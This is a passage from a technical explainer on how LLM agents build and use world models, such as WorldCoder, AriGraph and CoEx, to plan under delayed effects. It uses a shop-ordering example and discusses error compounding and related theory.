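A rollout is a series of such predictions, each starting from the result of the previous one. Suppose it is the morning of day 5, with 100 units on the shelf and no deliveries on the way. The agent can compare several dates for placing its next order. For each date, it can run one rollout in which the delivery arrives on time and another in which it arrives two days late, as one in five deliveries does.

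| Order on | Due | Sales lost if punctual | Sales lost if two days late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Day 6 | Day 11 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Day 7 | Day 12 | 5 | 35 | 11 |
| Day 9 | Day 14 | 35 | 65 | 41 |

Under the shop's standing instruction, the agent would wait until day 9. The rollouts show what that wait would cost before the shop loses any sales.

### The planning loop

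An agent can use any world model in the same loop.

1. **Propose actions.** A language model lists a few options, such as ordering today, ordering tomorrow or asking a second supplier.
2. **Predict the results.** Roll each option forward from the current state and its pending effects, far enough for the slowest relevant effect to arrive. A three-day forecast of a five-day order would include the payment but not the goods.
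3. **Check preconditions.** Do this at every predicted step. An advert on day 12 needs stock on day 12, whatever is on the shelf today.
4. **Choose** the option with the best predicted result, allowing for uncertainty.
5. **Act.** Take only the first step of the chosen plan, and store the prediction.
6. **Compare** the next observation with that prediction.
7. **Repair the model** if they differ, and start again.

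The last step takes the most judgment. If the model predicts 85 units in stock for day 6 and the agent counts 60, the agent's record of the state may be wrong because it forgot that an advert was running. The model may also lack a rule that adverts raise sales, or day 5 may simply have been busy. Changing the sales rate from 15 to 40 would fit day 5 but make the forecast wrong for every ordinary day, so a repaired model should also fit the earlier days in the log.

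Delay makes a faulty rule in the model harder to repair because the mismatch between prediction and outcome appears long after the agent applied the rule. If no goods arrive on day 5, the agent may have assumed the wrong delivery time on day 0. Storing each prediction with the rule that produced it makes such an error easier to find.

Developers can also train a model to follow part of this loop. In *WMLLM* (2026), a language model predicts the consequences of each candidate solution before trying it, and its prediction error is part of the training signal.

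### A program that the agent writes

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), an agent writes its world model as a Python program like the one above. The program, rather than the language model, simulates the world, and ordinary planning software searches that simulation for a good plan.

WorldCoder stores every transition it experiences, meaning the state, the action, the next state and the reward. To update its model of the environment, it gives GPT-4 a sample of these transitions and asks for a program that reproduces them. It then runs the program on all the stored transitions and returns any that the program got wrong, so that GPT-4 can correct the code. This can take up to 50 rounds, each of which adds another version of the program. WorldCoder usually refines the versions that explain the most data but sometimes tries others.

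The program must fit the data and also be optimistic, which means it must imply that some sequence of actions reaches the goal and earns a reward. If the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has never found, the program may include the assumption that touching the key earns a reward. The agent then looks for the key and corrects the program if the assumption was wrong.

The main experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built a working model of the game from its first 50 actions, and the model also worked for levels with more boxes. A ReAct agent solved only 15 percent of the basic levels, and deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens, which cost around $15, to write its model as a program, and could then act without calling GPT-4 again. It failed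 on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to their simple planner rather than the model.

GPT-4 almost certainly knew the rules of Sokoban already, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent would need more than 50 actions to learn how a shop with an unusual supplier works.

WorldCoder has no mechanism for delay. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that actions are deterministic. If the state included only the stock on the shelf, WorldCoder couldn't distinguish a shop with an order on the way from one without. Further rounds of correction wouldn't help, because no deterministic program can map the same state and action to two different results. If the state also included pending orders, a few lines of code could cover both cases. WorldCoder can therefore learn how a delay works only if someone has included the pending effect in the state.

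Later systems relax some of these limits. *Code World Model* (2026) cites work by Curtis and colleagues in which a language model helps build probabilistic programs for partly hidden environments. Such programs could represent both an unseen order and a one-in-five chance of delay. In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues turned written game rules into complete simulators that a planner can search, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). The survey also describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as sets of states with transitions that software can check.

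*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the game experiment. A language model wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and corrected them until they predicted every tested transition. A standard search algorithm using the Connect Four program then played against the same language model, which chose its own moves, and won by 29 games to 1. But perfect prediction scores don't guarantee good play, as the paper's title indicates. A model of the shop could correctly predict every ordinary day in the log and still have no rule for an empty shelf, the case that matters most for ordering.

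### A memory that the agent updates as it explores

Other agents keep an explicit record of the world's current state and leave most of the prediction to a language model. *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) stores the world as a graph of triples, such as "key, is in, kitchen". After each observation, a language model extracts new triples and compares them with the stored ones about the same objects. The software then deletes the outdated stored triples and adds the new ones.

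The graph works mainly as a map. The agent can issue a command to go to a distant room, and the software calculates a route from the stored spatial relations.

Anokhin and colleagues tested AriGraph in text games with GPT-4. In one game, the agent searches 12 rooms for keys and clues that lead to a treasure. The agent with AriGraph finished in about 50 steps, while agents with the full history, a running summary or similarity retrieval never finished. It also completed a version with 36 rooms and seven keys, where the others failed to find even the second key. All the agents used the same planning module, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the route-finding command depends on the graph, so it may account for some of AriGraph's lead. The scores average the best three of five runs, so they don't show how often each agent failed.

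AriGraph's triples change only when a new observation arrives. An order confirmation might produce the triple "order 114, arrives on, day 5", but the update doesn't use it to predict 100 units on day 5. The planning model has to find the triple and do the arithmetic.

*CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) splits the work between a planner that sets subgoals and an actor that carries them out. The agent's description of the world, called its belief state, has two parts. The first is a record of objects and locations, which ordinary code updates after every action. The second is a set of notes on progress and newly learned facts. After each subgoal, a language model checks whether the attempt succeeded and rewrites these notes. The planner reads both parts before setting the next subgoal.

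With GPT-4o-mini, CoEx completed 93.3 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 61.9 percent for a ReAct agent. Kim and Hwang's table gives a higher score, 95.0 percent, for WALL-E, a system that learns rules from earlier runs, although they call CoEx's score the highest. On 20 text adventures, CoEx made 55.5 percent of the possible progress on average and finished five games, while ReAct made 36.4 percent and finished two, though CoEx did worse than ReAct in three of the games. CoEx differs from ReAct in its planner as well as its memory, so these scores don't measure the effect of the belief state alone.

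One run shows both the benefit and the weakness of the notes. The agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin, but it repeatedly failed to pick up the first. It noted that the bar might have some restriction or unmet condition, so the planner chose the other one. The agent picked up the second bar after putting down a soap bottle it was carrying. It had probably needed a free hand, in which case the note attributed the failure to the wrong object. The agent still succeeded, but a planner relying on that note would avoid a usable bar of soap.

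CoEx doesn't treat delay specially either. The subgoal "order 100 units" would count as completed when the supplier confirms the order, five days before the goods arrive. The notes could mention the delivery, but CoEx has no field for a due date and no step that checks whether the goods arrived.

Luo and colleagues cite WorldCoder and CoEx to support their claim about robust planning. Both systems show that an explicit model can help an agent plan, but neither tests the delayed outcomes that the survey's argument starts from.

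### A language model that predicts the next state

The easiest way to model the environment is to have a language model predict the next observation. WebDreamer, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses a language model to predict the result of a click and judge how useful it would be before the agent clicks on the real page. This requires no program to simulate the environment and works wherever text can describe the situation.

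In the notation introduced earlier for partly observed environments, the correct prediction is

$$P(o' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, O(s', a, o').$$

A language model receives a prompt $c(s)$ that describes the true state $s$, never $s$ itself, and predicts from $P_\theta(o' \mid c(s), a)$. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a fixed prompt may omit evidence the prediction depends on and include much that is irrelevant. For instance, the model needs the order from day 0 to predict the state of the shelf on day 5.

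*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes two ways to update such a model. One trains the language model further on recorded transitions. The other leaves the language model unchanged and, for each prediction, retrieves the five stored transitions most similar to the current observation and action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also trains on next states, then adds a second stage that rewards success at the task.

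Retrieving similar transitions works badly when effects are delayed. When the shop has 15 units and the agent waits, the five closest examples will be other days with about 15 units. Some ended with a full shelf and others with an empty one, depending on orders that the retrieved observations don't include. A world model that receives only the last $H$ turns, as in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), has the same problem whenever a delay lasts longer than $H$ turns. Adding the list of pending effects to every prompt remedies this with little overhead.

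### Errors in rarely visited states

A model learns most about the situations it encounters most often. Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured prediction error in the less common ones. Their agent moved through artificial graphs of 100 to 1,000 states, and a language model predicted each next state from the information the memory system put in its prompt. They defined "tail error" as the share of wrong predictions in the less visited half of the states.

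Their method, the Core-Tail World Model, ranks the stored memories and gives the one at rank $r$ a share of the prompt proportional to

$$b(r;\tau) \propto r^{-\tau}.$$

With ten memories and $\tau = 1$, the top-ranked memory gets 34 percent of the space, the second gets 17 percent and the tenth gets 3 percent. A larger $\tau$ gives more of the space to the top-ranked memories. Low-ranked memories still appear, but only as a summary.

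| Memory | Prompt tokens per step | Tail error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3,601 | 100.0 |
| Similarity retrieval | 160 | 99.4 |
| Graph memory | 171 | 93.2 |
| Core-Tail World Model | 161 | 80.5 |

In unfamiliar states, the method predicted better than graph memory but was still wrong four times in five. Across all predictions, it was wrong only 21 percent of the time, so an agent that judged the model by its overall error rate would have little warning of how unreliable the model was in unfamiliar states.

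Song and Cai also compared different allocations with almost the same number of tokens. Tail error rose to 86.1 percent when every memory got equal space, 88.9 percent when the ranks were shuffled and 91.7 percent when they were reversed, so the gain came from the ranking and not from extra text. A later version of the paper renames the method a memory controller, a better description because the method decides what goes into the prompt and doesn't predict anything.

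The full history's score of 100 percent is odd, since the prompt contained every earlier transition. It suggests the model had trouble using the long prompt, so a stronger model might do much better with it.

Planning makes the problem worse because a search tends to try things that the agent has rarely done. For example, *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. A model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the ones a search most needs to recognize, so *MLE-World* keeps failed runs in the training data. By the same reasoning, the shop's agent should keep its few records of late and canceled deliveries, even when it condenses the records of hundreds of ordinary days.

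### How errors add up over a rollout

If each predicted step is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that $n$ steps in a row are correct is $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

At 98 percent accuracy per step, a rollout is more likely than not to contain an error after 35 steps. At 99.9 percent, that takes 693 steps. Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore let an agent plan much further ahead.

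Replanning shortens the time errors last but doesn't reduce their number. If a wrong prediction makes every later one wrong until the agent observes the environment, and observing corrects all errors, then an agent with 98 percent accuracy per step that never observes will mispredict about 19 of 50 states on average. Observing after every fifth step lowers that to about three, and observing after every step lowers it to about one. This is why the planning loop carries out only one action before checking.

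That calculation assumes the error is visible. If the supplier never registered the shop's order, the shelf will match the forecast on days 1 to 4, and the agent will find the error only on day 5. More frequent stock counts wouldn't help. The agent has to check the pending effect directly, for example by looking up the order's status on day 1.

A successful action doesn't prove that the agent's model of the world is correct either. For example, an agent can pay for an advert while wrongly expecting to have something to sell. *World Model Science* (2026) compares the state implied by an agent's behavior with the true state, and separately records whether each action was valid.

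Real errors can also have smaller or larger effects than the formula predicts. If the model predicts two units left at closing time when there are none, an order of 100 the next morning makes the mistake almost irrelevant. But a program with a wrong delivery time repeats that mistake for every order, although it adds no random errors, however long the rollout. A language model can make an error at any step, even when it has stated the rule correctly.

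Performance can also fall more suddenly than $p^n$ suggests. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) increased the number of things an agent had to track and how strongly they depended on one another. Agents went from reliable success to failure over a narrow range of these settings. Using a stronger or weaker model moved the point of collapse but didn't remove it. The agent's picture of the world generally became inaccurate before the agent took any invalid action, so comparing its predictions with observations should give earlier warning than waiting for tool errors.

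### What the theory proves

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

A stall owner who sees only the morning clouds has to choose each day whether to sell umbrellas or sun hats. The stall might move to a rainier town, or smoke from a fire might darken the sky. The owner has to respond differently to these changes, because rain causes people to buy umbrellas and smoke doesn't. Someone who observed the owner's choices under enough such changes could work out which variables cause which.

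The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that no single decision is best in every case. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine its reward, just as choosing umbrellas doesn't alter the weather. The theorem doesn't cover the shop's order, because the order affects sales only by changing the stock five days later.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with sequences of actions. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in order, and achieves each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone with access to the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

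$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof infers what the agent expects from the choices it makes. Suppose a supplier is punctual 80 percent of the time, and the agent can choose between the goal that more than $r$ of its next ten orders arrive on time and the goal that at most $r$ do. For $r = 7$, a good agent picks "more than seven", which has a 68 percent chance. For $r = 8$, it picks "at most eight", because nine or more punctual orders have only a 38 percent chance. This switch shows that the agent expects about eight in ten orders to be punctual, even if it has never stated a probability.

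Longer goals give a tighter estimate of the transition probabilities. With $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error falls from 0.19 for goals with 11 subgoals to 0.06 for goals with 101. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about these probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly.

This theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the full state. The shop breaks most of these conditions. Suppliers change, an advert that has run can't be taken back, and the agent can't see the order in transit. Full observation matters most here, because an agent that sees the full state also sees any pending effects. The theorem is therefore about learning how the environment works and doesn't address how an agent remembers effects that haven't arrived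 yet.

Both results recover the model from the agent's choices, which could come from the weights of a neural network, from reasoning over a log in the prompt, or from a program in a file, so neither result requires an explicit external memory. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains the information, not that the agent consults a separate model when it plans. Neither theorem shows that adding a graph or a simulator will help, since a capable agent may already have the same knowledge in another form.

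### Does an explicit model earn its cost?

A useful comparison would give two agents the same computing budget and let only one use part of it for an explicit model of the environment. The 29–1 result in Connect Four comes close in some ways, because both players relied on the same language model. But one player paid for its program once and then ran a search on ordinary hardware, while the other paid $0.001 to $0.005 per game for language-model calls. It isn't clear how the second player would have done with a budget for much longer reasoning.

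*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) pitted language models against an agent with a trained world model in a board game where rows of cells grow and shrink. The world-model agent won about 79 percent of the games and the language models about 11 percent. The language models lost most of the rest by making invalid moves, sometimes because they lost count of a row's length and chose a cell that no longer existed. This is direct evidence that tracking state in ordinary software prevents some errors. But the world-model agent had trained on this game, and one of its opponents was GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

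CoEx's token use is also hard to compare. Kim and Hwang report that its actor used 70 percent of the tokens, the planner 18 percent, and the updates to the belief state 12 percent. They call the overhead minimal, but the total can't be worked out from these percentages. If the actor alone used as many tokens as a whole ReAct agent, CoEx would use about 43 percent more, and a ReAct agent given that many extra tokens might also have scored higher.

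A fair test for the shop would run three versions of the agent for a simulated year, all using the same language model. The first would reason from its log, the second would keep a list of pending effects, and the third would also write and repair a simulator. Each would get the same total compute, including whatever it uses to build and correct its model, so the first could reason for longer. The test would vary the delivery time and change the supplier's reliability halfway through. A simulator would probably be worth building when the agent makes many similar decisions, because it can reuse the program for all of them. For a decision that comes up once, a few lines of arithmetic on the pending orders may be enough.
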